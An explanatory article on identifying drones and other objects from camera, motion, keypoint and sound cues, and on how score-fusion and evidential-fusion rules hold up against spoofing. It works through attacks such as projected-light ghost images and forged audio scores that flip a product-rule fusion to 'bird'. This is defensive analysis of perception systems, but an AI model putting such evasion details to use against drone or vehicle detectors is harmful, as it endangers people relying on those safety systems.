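# Identifying objects by sight, motion and sound together, and how well this resists spoofing

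## Cues, channels and attackers

Machine perception uses sensors and learned models to detect, locate and classify nearby objects. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras, harbour patrols and airport drone detectors all depend on it. Many of them identify an object chiefly by its appearance in a camera image, which can easily mislead and can also be forged. For example, a small drone and a gull fill the same few pixels when they are far enough away. A common remedy is corroboration, which means accepting an identification only to the extent that other evidence supports it, such as how the object moves, where its parts lie and what it sounds like. Engineers want corroboration because it should reduce mistakes, and security researchers want it because it should make deception harder, but a design can do one well and the other badly.

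### One small object over a runway

Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund (2022) built a drone detection system, described in *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities*, and set it up beside the runway at Halmstad in Sweden. It is a convenient example because its parts are ordinary: a video camera, a thermal camera, a fish-eye camera, a microphone and a laptop.

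The fish-eye camera covers half the horizon. Software compares each of its frames with a model of the empty background, and when something moves, a motorised mount turns the two narrower cameras towards it. Each narrower camera feeds a detector, a neural network trained on labelled images. For every object it finds, the detector returns a bounding box (the rectangle around the object), a class (here airplane, bird, drone or helicopter) and a confidence, a score for how strongly the network's output favours that class. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, point out that the usual kind of output layer can produce a high score whether the network has strong evidence for a class or almost none.

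Each box belongs to a single frame, so a tracker links boxes across frames into a track, the sequence of positions or boxes that the system assigns to one object. The Halmstad system does this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts from past motion where each box should appear next. The software then pairs predictions with new detections so that the distances between them stay small. Detection errors can cause tracking errors. For example, if the detector puts a box around a patch of cloud, the tracker may start a track on it.

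Written out, a track is a short list of numbers. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, whose defence PercepGuard compares a road user's label with its motion, write it as

$$B = \{b_1, \dots, b_N\}, \qquad b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ give the centre of the box in frame $i$, and $h_i$ and $w_i$ its height and width. There is no colour or texture in it, and yet motion tells a good deal about class. *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025) reports 96% accuracy in sorting aircraft by their trajectories, over 300 that the model had not met in training. It had trouble where one would expect trouble: quadcopters and helicopters hover, climb and descend in much the same way, and the scores for the two sometimes came out near 51% and 49%.

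A pose model then locates keypoints, which are parts of the object such as a wing tip, a wheel or an elbow. *Towards Agile Vision-Based Multi-UAV Flight* (2026) describes a version that needs only one ordinary colour camera. A network marks the keypoints in the image, and a geometric method called Perspective-n-Point calculates the position and orientation that would put those parts at those pixels. The method needs the object's true dimensions, so it must assume what the object is before it can calculate the pose. According to *MF-UAVPose6D* (2026), the network misplaces keypoints slightly at long range, or when there is motion blur or little surface texture, and the geometric step can amplify these errors.

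An audio classifier usually works from a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis, frequency along the other and loudness shown as brightness. Rotor blades appear in it as a series of lines at multiples of the rate at which the blades pass. The system built by Svanström and colleagues keeps the latest second of audio and updates it twenty times a second. It reduces each short window of that audio to thirteen numbers and passes these to a network that returns a class and a confidence.

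That network has only three classes: drone, helicopter and background. If the camera's label is "bird", the only audio label consistent with it is "background". A drone too far away to hear would also get "background", so that label is weak evidence that the object is a bird.

### Cue and channel

A cue is a kind of evidence about what an object is, and a channel is the physical path by which evidence arrives. The four cues described so far are appearance, motion, keypoints and sound, but they arrive through only two channels because the first three all come through a camera. An attacker who alters the image therefore alters the data used to produce the label, the track and the keypoints.

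All three may not then change in the way the attacker wants. A pattern that makes a detector mistake a car for a person won't necessarily make a keypoint model find elbows on the car. For *VOGUES*, a defence that matches tracked objects against their parts, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose keypoint models whose weaknesses differ from those of the detector and tracker. Agreement between cues within one channel therefore gives some protection against spoofing, but how much depends on the models and can only be measured by attacking them.

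The same cue, such as motion, can arrive through different channels. A camera shows motion across the image plane, where a near, slow object and a far, fast one may trace the same path, while radar can measure distance and speed directly. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) reports that surveys of drone surveillance list four types of sensor: cameras, radio antennas, radar and microphones.

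A separate channel does not automatically supply useful evidence. Radar is physically independent of the camera, but it also confuses small drones with birds because the two return echoes of similar strength. The hobby drone in the Halmstad tests has a radar cross-section of about 0.02 square metres. The flicker of its propellers would distinguish it from a bird, but the propeller echoes are 20 to 25 decibels weaker than the echo from the body, a hundredth of the power or less.

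Channels can be more or less independent of one another. Golovchits and colleagues treat colour video, sound and radio as roughly independent because they measure different physical phenomena, but they expect colour and infrared video of one scene to overlap. The Halmstad system also has a receiver for ADS-B, the radio message in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position and, optionally, its category, which can be "UAV". This channel relies on the aircraft to identify itself, so whoever controls the transmitter can choose the category it reports.

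Designers use several cues together in two main ways. Confidence fusion combines the scores from different cues for each possible identity, by averaging or a more elaborate method, and the system uses the combined scores to choose the identity. A consistency check raises an alarm when two cues disagree, but doesn't change the identity. PercepGuard and VOGUES are both consistency checks, so after an alarm from either, a person or another part of the system must still decide what the object is.

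### Bad luck and bad intent

A misidentification is a wrong identity, whatever its cause, and many happen without an attacker. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, trained drone-sound classifiers on recordings from Ukraine. They tuned the models on winter recordings from combat zones and field tests, then ran the final test on spring recordings made only in combat zones, at places new to the models. Recall, the share of real drone clips that a model finds, fell from 97.0% on the winter set to 73.9% on the spring set for their strongest pair of models. Wind and machinery make noise at the same low frequencies as drones, and microphones near the ground pick up a lot of it.

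Spoofing means supplying a false signal or appearance so that the system misidentifies an object. It includes plain disguise, such as a drone with the shape and colours of a gull, which might also fool a person. It also includes adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input computed to make a particular kind of model err. To a person, such a change may look like a meaningless smear of colour.

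Wind noise on a gusty night ruins the microphone's evidence for harmless and hostile aircraft alike, but the camera usually still works. An attacker can wait for such a night and concentrate on fooling the camera. They can also approach at a distance where keypoints blur, or from a direction where radar coverage is thin. The system's relevant strength is therefore how well it resists the attacker's chosen trick at the chosen time and from the chosen direction, which an average over a test set does not measure.

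A classifier can be highly accurate on honest data and still fail completely when someone with the right equipment attacks it. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of test images but wrong on every image that contains a certain patch. If no test image contains the patch, the score stays at 99%. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) showed something similar in *GhostImage*. They projected patterned light into camera lenses, so that stray reflections inside the lens formed a false image where the attacker wanted it. Their success rate reached 100% at short range and fell sharply with distance. They did not alter the classifiers, so accuracy on ordinary pictures did not change.

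If two cues each err independently one time in ten, both err together one time in a hundred, so it is reasonable to expect that combining them helps against noise. That calculation is misleading when an attacker forges both cues, because they then fail together as often as the forgery works. Vilhurin and colleagues mention sound mimicry as a tactic to prepare for, but their 73.9% figure is for drones whose operators were presumably not trying to make them sound like something else.

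### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

A claim that a system is "robust to attack" is meaningful only if it describes the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. Security papers on perception tend to state the same three.

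Attackers differ in what they can control. They may control the object itself, by painting it or attaching a sticker or a screen to it. They may control the scene around it, for example by projecting a picture of a person onto the road. They may interfere with the sensor, as GhostImage does with light; other researchers have used sound waves to disrupt a camera's stabiliser. The strongest attackers control the data and can rewrite pixels after the camera has captured them. Man, Muller and colleagues reasonably exclude this last case from PercepGuard's scope because someone with such access could probably rewrite the system's decisions too, which makes it a problem for intrusion detection. Muller and colleagues do test VOGUES against it, as a harder test than physical attacks would allow.

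Interference with the sensor introduces a false signal before the data are digitized. Encryption and access control only protect the data from tampering after that point, so they protect the false data too.

Older work on adversarial perturbations required the change to be too small for a person to notice. Work on vehicles and drones mostly drops that limit, since no person is checking the frames. The attacker is instead limited by the size of the patch, the brightness needed to show up in daylight, and the price of the equipment.

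A single-channel attack alters one channel and leaves the others accurate. A coordinated attack alters several channels so that they support the same false conclusion, for example with a decoy that looks like a bird and carries nothing that sounds like a drone. Altering both the label and the keypoints in one camera's image is still a single-channel attack, because both cues come from the same channel.

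Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and parameters, a black-box attacker can only feed the system inputs and observe the results, and grey-box covers anything in between. An attacker may also know more about one component than another. The better-informed attacker in GhostImage knows everything about the classifier but treats the camera as a black box, and learns how it behaves by experimenting on another camera of the same model.

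An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and tries to satisfy it as well as fool the detector. An attacker may have every parameter of the detector without knowing that a second model compares its labels with the object's track, so catching that attacker is an easy test for a defence. PercepGuard also considers an attacker who has the defence's parameters and designs each perturbation to get past both the detector and the defence.

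Attackers have three basic goals, though papers name them differently. A relabelling attack makes the system give an object the wrong class, such as classifying a drone as a bird or a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A suppression attack makes the system miss an object. A creation attack makes the system report an object that isn't there. At an airport that closes when someone sights a drone, a phantom drone may do nearly as much harm as a real one.

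Corroboration is not equally effective against these attacks. After relabelling, there is still a box and a track, so a check has something to compare with the false class. After suppression, there may be no box at all, and the other cues help only if they can find the object unaided. A defence that starts by checking whether a track fits its label cannot run in that case. In a creation attack, the attacker must supply the phantom object with whatever other evidence the system checks for.

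Tracker hijacking, which VOGUES was built to catch, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. The object keeps its correct class, but its bounding box drifts to a false position. For example, the system still recognizes a pedestrian but places them on the pavement instead of in front of the car.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, that a false reading does harm only if it survives fusion and the later stages of processing. Those later stages can also help the attacker. Because real detectors miss frames, a tracker bridges gaps between detections, so a forgery that works in most frames can come out of the tracker as one unbroken false track.

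### Two error rates

Judging a consistency check requires both its detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest cases it flags. Many papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Neither rate means much alone, since a check that flags every case has a detection rate of 100%. The detection rate is easy to confuse with recall, which here is the share of objects the system finds.

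When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that one track in a thousand is an attack, and that the check flags 95% of attacks and 3% of genuine tracks. In a thousand tracks it will raise about 31 alarms, of which about one is real. A car that brakes at every alarm will not stay on the market, and an operator who gets thirty false alarms for each real one will start to ignore them.

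A detection rate also depends on the attacks used in the test. The same check can detect a much smaller share of attacks by people who know about it than by people who don't. An attack that evades the check may still fail, because evading it may have spoiled the forgery. Spoofing succeeds when the system accepts the false identity and no alarm stops the attack.

To test whether corroboration reduces ordinary misidentification, one can run the system with and without the extra cue on data without spoofing attempts and count the errors. Testing whether it reduces successful spoofing requires someone to attack both versions with the same resources, knowing about the extra cue when attacking the version that uses it.

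## How confidences are combined

A perception system can combine several cues into one identity at different stages. Svanström and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges sensor data before detection, from late fusion, which merges the detectors' results. Researchers who recognise people by face, iris or voice divide the process more finely. *Fusion of Face and Iris Biometrics* lists five levels, starting with the signal itself. The main choice is whether to fuse raw data, learned features or final scores.

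### Raw data, features and scores

Fusing raw data means merging the measurements before any model analyses them. Software might stack a thermal image on a colour image of the same scene, so that every pixel has a heat reading as well as red, green and blue values, and pass the stack to a single detector. The stack keeps everything the sensors recorded, but the images must line up in space and time. This is possible with two cameras on one mount but not with a camera and a microphone, because a sound recording has no pixels to line up.

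A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces any scores. Feature fusion joins the lists from several networks and trains another network on the result. *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition* (Farhadipour, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) uses feature fusion to recognise people in webcam recordings, combining 512 numbers for the face, 768 for upper-body motion and 256 for the voice. The combining network can learn relations that are lost in separate scores, such as a rotor pitch that rises as a drone climbs. But it needs training examples in which every channel recorded the same object, and it is hard to tell which cue decided the result.

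In score fusion, each cue has its own classifier, and a formula combines the scores. Engineers can then replace one sensor without retraining the other classifiers, and the operator of the Halmstad system can change each sensor's weight while it runs. A consistency check can also compare the separate scores. The scores discard detail, but a single classifier trained on all the data does not always do better. In *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers* (1998), van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues trained classifiers on different sets of measurements of the same digits. Training one classifier on all the measurements together did not lower the number of errors.

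### Averages and products

Take two classes, and let $p_i$ be the score that cue $i$ gives to "drone", so that "bird" gets $1-p_i$. For $n$ cues, the average and the weighted sum are

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

The product rule multiplies the scores for each class and rescales the results to add up to one. It is easier to follow in odds. A score of 0.8 means odds of four to one, and in general the odds are $p/(1-p)$. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If a drone and a bird are equally likely before any evidence arrives (equal priors), multiplying scores amounts to adding log-odds:

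$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

Suppose sound, keypoints and motion give "drone" scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying the corresponding odds of 4, 2.33 and 9 to one gives 84 to one, or a probability of about 0.99. Averaging the scores gives 0.80. Multiplication treats each cue as independent evidence, so agreement increases confidence, while an average can never exceed the highest score.

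In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) derived both the product rule and the average from Bayes' theorem. The product rule follows if the cues are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true class is fixed, an error in one cue doesn't help predict errors in the others. To derive the average, they also assumed that every score is close to the prior. They wrote each score as the prior times $1+\delta$, expanded the product, and dropped every term containing two or more of the small $\delta$s. As they admit, this assumption is false whenever a cue is informative, but the average still beat the other rules in their experiments, which included identifying people by frontal face, profile and voice.

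They attribute this to estimation errors in real scores, which affect the average less than the product. If a score that should be 0.01 comes out as 0.001, the error changes an average of three cues by 0.003, but with a product it changes the odds tenfold.

NIST, the US standards institute, reached a different ranking when it compared eight ways of fusing scores from three fingerprint and three face recognition systems. Logistic regression and the product of likelihood ratios worked best. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a given score is for a genuine match than for an impostor, and it is estimated from recorded scores. The product rule probably did well there because converting the scores to likelihood ratios had already corrected them.

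That correction is a form of calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of the objects that get 0.8 for "drone" are drones. The product rule depends heavily on calibration. If the audio classifier is overconfident and doubles its log-odds, its 0.8 becomes 0.94, and the product counts the microphone's evidence twice. Dependent cues cause the same problem. If the motion score merely repeated a keypoint score of 0.9, the product would report odds of 81 to one when the evidence supports only nine to one, while the average would stay at 0.9. In the worked example, keypoints and motion share a camera, so 0.99 is probably too high.

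Logistic regression can compensate for some of this. It fits a weight for each cue on labelled examples,

$$L = a + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and tends to give weights below one to cues that are overconfident or that duplicate each other. The constant $a$ can absorb unequal priors, which matter a great deal. If only one object in a hundred is a drone, the odds of 84 to one shrink by a factor of 99 to about 0.85 to one, and the probability of a drone falls from 0.99 to 0.46.

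### One forged score

Now an attacker forges the sound so that the audio classifier gives "drone" only 0.001, while keypoints and motion still give 0.7 and 0.9.

| Rule | Honest sound (0.8) | Forged sound (0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Product | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds capped at ±2 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Under the product rule, the forged sound score outweighs the genuine sight and motion scores, because it gives odds of 999 to one for a bird, while they together give 21 to one for a drone. Any sound score below about 0.045 would have reversed the answer. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a score close enough to zero can outweigh any fixed number of moderate scores. Before this was applied to spoofing, Kittler and colleagues had called the product a severe rule because one near-zero score is enough to exclude a class.

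In an average with three equal weights, a forged cue can lower the result by at most a third of that cue's genuine score, which happens when the score drops to zero. A cue with a larger weight can lower the result by more. If sound had a weight of 0.38 or more and the other two cues shared the rest, the forged sound score would change the weighted sum's result to "bird" as well.

The third rule limits each cue's log-odds before adding them:

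$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\left(-2,\ \min\!\left(2,\ \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)\right).$$

Sound now contributes −2 instead of −6.9, and motion 2 instead of 2.2, so the two cancel and leave the keypoint score of 0.70. A cap of 2 keeps each cue's confidence between 0.12 and 0.88, which is about right if there is a one in four chance that an extreme reading means nothing. The cap does very little harm while all three cues work, but at night, when perhaps only the microphone is useful, the system could never be more than 88% confident. Halving every weight in the sum of log-odds would not have helped, because it shrinks the genuine evidence as much as the forged.

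Calibration offers little protection against spoofing. Checking that a score of 0.001 is accurate takes thousands of recordings with scores that low. The result then holds only for similar recordings, and an attacker picks inputs unlike them.

The average and the capped rule withstand this forgery partly because the unforged cues are strong. If keypoints and motion had each given 0.7, the average would have fallen to 0.47 and the capped rule to 0.42, so both would have chosen "bird". With only two cues, the average has no advantage over the product. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proves that for two classes and two classifiers, the arithmetic and geometric means always pick the same class, because $p_1p_2$ exceeds $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ exactly when $p_1+p_2$ exceeds one.

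Kittler and colleagues also derive rules that use the highest, lowest or median score for each class. With the forged sound, the highest scores are 0.9 for "drone" and 0.999 for "bird", so the most extreme cue decides the result and the highest-score rule gives "bird". Kittler and colleagues suggest the median because it does not depend on how extreme an outlying score is.

### Accepting, rejecting and voting

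Some systems combine decisions instead of scores. Each channel accepts or rejects a claimed identity, such as a passport holder's name or the label "bird". A false acceptance lets an impostor through, and a false rejection turns away a genuine object. AND accepts only if every channel accepts, OR accepts if any channel does, and two-of-three voting needs two acceptances. If the channels err independently and each has a false-acceptance rate $a$ and a false-rejection rate $r$, three channels give

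| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $a^3$ | $1-(1-r)^3$ |
| OR | $1-(1-a)^3$ | $r^3$ |
| Two of three | $3a^2-2a^3$ | $3r^2-2r^3$ |

These rules need only a threshold for each channel, not calibrated scores, but the formulas assume that the channels' errors are independent. The figures below assume that each channel wrongly accepts 2% of impostors and rejects 5% of genuine objects. In the third column, an attacker has forged one channel so that it always accepts. In the last column, no channel is forged, but half of each channel's false acceptances come from a shared cause that makes all three channels err together.

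| Rule | Genuine rejected | Impostors accepted | Accepted, one channel forged | Accepted, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| OR | 0.01% | 5.9% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.12% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

With honest channels, two-of-three voting accepts fewer impostors and rejects fewer genuine objects than a single channel does. If one channel is forged, it accepts 4% of impostors, twice as many as one honest channel would alone, because the attacker needs an error from only one of the remaining two. AND accepts far fewer impostors after a forgery, but it rejects one genuine object in seven. An attacker can also make AND reject everything just by jamming one channel. With one channel jammed, two-of-three voting would reject 9.8% of genuine objects, and OR only 0.25%.

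Whether a system uses AND or OR depends on the identity in question. Svanström and colleagues describe an earlier detector that reports a drone if its audio, video or radio component finds one, because its designers considered a missed drone worse than a false alarm. This rule is OR for "drone" and AND for "harmless", so a drone must get past all three components to pass as harmless.

Daugman shows in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* that adding a channel can also increase total errors. He combines a test that wrongly accepts one impostor in a thousand and wrongly rejects one genuine person in a thousand with a weaker test that makes each error once in a hundred times. In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine people, the better test alone makes 200 errors, while the two combined by either AND or OR make 1,100. Each rule still removes nearly all errors of one kind, and AND, which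 removes false acceptances, may suit someone worried mainly about impostors. To avoid increasing the total, the weaker test needs a different threshold, so that under AND, for example, it rarely rejects anyone genuine.

The last column of the table shows how much AND depends on independence. For two channels with the same error rate $a$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, both err together with probability

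$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a).$$

Two independent channels that each fail 2% of the time fail together about four times in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about 24 times in 10,000. The shared cause assumed in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and it raises AND's false acceptances more than a thousandfold, from 0.0008% to 1%. A fourth or fifth channel would then hardly help, since the shared cause would affect it too. OR accepts fewer impostors than it would if errors were independent, because coinciding errors affect fewer objects. Fog, distance and a common training set can all produce shared errors without an attacker, so anyone who quotes $a^3$ should have measured how often the channels fail together.

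### Weights that depend on the input

A microphone deserves less weight on a windy night than on a calm one, and fixed weights can't reflect this. Quality-weighted fusion calculates new weights for each input. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, worked out when it should beat fixed weights. For two classes and a weighted sum of classifier outputs, they prove that with high probability

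$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,(\hat E_i + R_i) \;+\; \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(w_i,\ell_i) \;+\; \text{a term that shrinks with more data}.$$

Here $\hat E_i$ is the training error of cue $i$, $R_i$ measures how flexible its classifier is, and $\ell_i$ is its loss, which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Fixed weights make the covariance zero, so variable weights with the same averages have an equal or lower bound if no weight correlates positively with its own cue's loss. A cue's weight should therefore tend to fall when the cue is wrong.

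The theorem compares upper limits on the error, so a method with the lower limit can still make more errors. It also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. QMF, the fusion method built on this result, lowers a cue's weight in proportion to an uncertainty calculated from the outputs of that cue's classifier. The plain estimate did not follow the actual errors closely enough, so Zhang and colleagues added a training step to strengthen the link between uncertainty and error. A good forgery reverses this link by producing a wrong score with low uncertainty, so the cue gets a high weight despite its high loss, and the theorem's condition no longer holds.

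Learned gating leaves the weights to a network. In the system by Farhadipour and colleagues, a small network gives each channel a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and the fused class scores are

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2\,\mathbf{p}_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

The system squares each confidence, so a channel with confidence 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.3. A separate gate multiplies each of 960 joined features by its own factor between 0 and 1, and a classifier produces a second set of scores from the result. The system averages the two sets and adds a fifth of the output of a correction network, which is trained to repair typical mistakes. Only test results support these formulas, not a theorem. During training the researchers added noise and blanked out features, which should teach the network to give less weight to a damaged or missing channel. This doesn't teach it to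 discount a clean recording of somebody else's voice.

### An explicit "don't know"

A score of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there isn't any. Evidential fusion separates the two cases using Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that lets some belief remain unassigned. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) brought the theory to deep networks with several inputs, or "views". Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the method and supplied proofs in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*.

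For each of $K$ classes, a network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$. From these amounts one calculates a belief $b_k$ in each class and an uncertainty $u$, the "don't know" mass:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1), \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad \sum_k b_k + u = 1.$$

No evidence at all gives $u=1$. To combine two cues, one multiplies their masses, throws away the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest:

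$$b_k = \frac{b_k^1\,(b_k^2 + u^2) + u^1\,b_k^2}{1-C}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1u^2}{1-C}, \qquad C = \sum_{i\ne j} b_i^1 b_j^2.$$

The superscripts number the cues, and $C$ measures their conflict. A cue with $u=1$ leaves the other unchanged, so a microphone that picks up nothing does no harm, provided its network outputs "don't know" ($u=1$) and not "background".

Han and colleagues prove four results about adding a new cue to an existing opinion. Belief in the true class does not fall if the new cue supports that class at least as strongly as the old opinion supported any class. If the new cue is very uncertain, it can lower that belief only by a limited amount. The combined uncertainty is never higher than before, and it rises and falls with the uncertainties of the old opinion and the new cue. A confident forgery meets neither of the first two conditions, because it gives the true class little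 support and has low uncertainty.

The third result looks like an advantage, but it is the one that later work attacks. Suppose the camera gives belief 0.8 to "drone" and leaves 0.2 uncertain, while a forged sound gives 0.9 to "bird" and leaves 0.1. The conflict is 0.72. After rescaling, "bird" gets 0.64, "drone" 0.29, and the uncertainty is 0.07, lower than either cue had alone. Conflict does raise it somewhat, since two cues that agreed this strongly would have left 0.02. Still, two flat contradictions have produced a more certain system. The reason is visible if one rewrites the rule in terms of evidence:

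$$e_k = e_k^1 + e_k^2 + \frac{e_k^1 e_k^2}{K}.$$

Evidence only accumulates, so uncertainty can only fall.

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object to this with an example. Two people watch coloured balls come out of a box and disagree about the colour of a red one. One of them is colour-blind, but nobody knows which, so it would be odd to become more certain after hearing both. The paper's method, ECML, averages the evidence instead, $e_k = (e_k^1+e_k^2)/2$. Xu and colleagues prove that uncertainty then rises if the new cue is more uncertain than the old opinion and falls if the new cue is less uncertain.

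This fixes less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues say that uncertainty would increase for conflicting inputs, but the formula for it,

$$u = \frac{2u^1u^2}{u^1+u^2},$$

contains no measure of conflict. In the example it gives 0.13, down from the camera's 0.2, and the answer is still "bird", with belief 0.60 against 0.27. ECML does calculate a separate degree of conflict, by multiplying the distance between the two cues' class probabilities by the certainty of both. Here it comes to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. ECML uses this number in training, to make the networks agree on normal data, and a designer could also use it to raise an alarm.

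ECML handled conflicting views better in tests. When Xu and colleagues added noise to some views and mismatched others, it identified 84% of faces in a set of 68 people, compared with 62% for the original evidential method. Averaging may explain only part of this improvement, because ECML also trains its networks differently.

Other researchers have found similar faults. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) notes that Dempster–Shafer fusion assumes consistent views. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) learns a discount factor for each view's evidence. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) again rejects the idea that more certain opinions must always lower uncertainty. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025)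 deals with attacks but still uses Dempster's rule to combine the views, after cleaning up each view's features.

### Uncertainties on different scales

Evidential fusion has a further problem even when all the cues agree. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, show that the usual training does not put the evidence from different networks on a common scale. With two classes, a network with evidence of 4 and 1 has an uncertainty of 0.29, while one with evidence of 40 and 10 has an uncertainty of 0.04. The evidence favours the first class four to one in both networks, but the second has far more weight in the combined result. Changing only the number of layers in one network changed the evidence it produced from the same input.

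They also prove that any rule that calculates weights only from each view's own summary, such as its uncertainty, must lose accuracy whenever the best weights depend on how the views relate to one another. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, so moving away from the best weights always raises the loss by at least a definite amount. Their alternative, TMUR, trains a router network that takes all the views as input and sets the weights. The theorem shows that such a router has information the simpler rules lack, but not that training will teach it to use that information well.

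The measurements suggest that the router partly learned how much to trust each view. Across networks, average weight correlated with accuracy at nearly 0.8, but for single inputs the correlation between a network's weight and whether it was right was only 0.18. The router had learned to identify generally reliable views much better than to detect when a particular view is wrong, which matters more for resisting spoofing. A router that takes every view as input also gives an attacker a new way to interfere, because a forged view can change the weights of the genuine ones.

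The same paper measures how well calibrated the fused scores are using the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Over eight datasets, the error averaged 18% for TMUR and 26% for the best earlier method. The original evidential method's error ranged from 6% to 88%. On the set of 68 faces its error was 74% although it named 91% of the people correctly, so its scores must have been far too low. A likely cause is that the formula for $S$ adds 1 for every class. With 68 classes, ten units of evidence for one person and none for the others produce a probability of only 14%. Methods designed to give trustworthy uncertainty therefore need the same calibration tests as any other.

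### False alarms when attacks are rare

The thirty or so false alarms per attack in the earlier example come from a simple formula, which also holds for an alarm based on a conflict score. If a share $\pi$ of all tracks are attacks and the check flags a share $f$ of honest tracks, then for each attack there are

$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that is about 5 when one track in a hundred is an attack, 50 when it is one in a thousand, and 500 when it is one in ten thousand. These figures count every attack, including those the check misses. To get the number of false alarms for each attack it catches, one divides by the detection rate. At one attack in a thousand, reaching one false alarm per attack requires a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

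Repeated checks raise the chance that a track sets off a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, ten checks will set off at least one alarm on about 40% of genuine tracks. Errors in successive video frames are not independent, so the real figure is lower than 40%, but still above 5%.

Voting can reduce the number of false alarms. In the second example, each of the three channels can serve as a check that flags 5% of honest tracks and misses 2% of attacks, again with one attack in a thousand. Raising an alarm when any check flags a track gives about 143 false alarms per attack. Requiring two flags gives about seven and still catches 99.9% of attacks. Requiring all three gives one false alarm for every eight attacks and catches 94%, but an attacker who can pass any one check is then never caught.

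## Ordinary misidentification with several cues

Svanström and colleagues published results from their Halmstad drone detector between 2020 and 2022. Newer detectors would probably score higher on the same footage, but the Halmstad logs are still useful because they show, reading by reading, how one cue corrects another.

### What 78% means at Halmstad

Svanström, Englund and Alonso-Fernandez (2020), in *Real-Time Drone Detection and Tracking With Visible, Thermal and Acoustic Sensors*, first tested each sensor alone on ten-second clips. They sorted the video clips by the target's width in the thermal image, with at least 15 pixels counting as close, 5 to 15 as medium, and less than 5 as distant. The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of a detector's reports that are right) and equal 1 when there are no errors.

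| Sensor | Close | Medium | Distant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Video camera | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Microphone | – | – | – | 0.93 |

The microphone's lead is misleading because its score comes from only 15 clips in three classes and isn't broken down by distance. In the field, it could detect a drone only within 35 to 45 metres. Both cameras also did worse at a distance, with recall for drones falling from 0.88 in close clips to 0.48 in distant ones for the thermal camera, and from 0.95 to 0.55 for the video camera.

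About ten times a second, the system multiplies each sensor's confidence by an adjustable weight and adds up the results for each class. It then adds the last ten sums for each class, which cover about a second, and reports the class with the highest total. The operator can also require a minimum number of sensors to detect something before the system reports anything.

To test the fused output, Svanström and colleagues went through screen recordings and counted 73 "detection opportunities", periods in which a drone stayed continuously in view of both cameras. These lasted from a fraction of a second to 28 seconds. The system reported a drone at some point in 78% of them (about 57), compared with 67% (about 49) for the video camera, the best single sensor by this measure.

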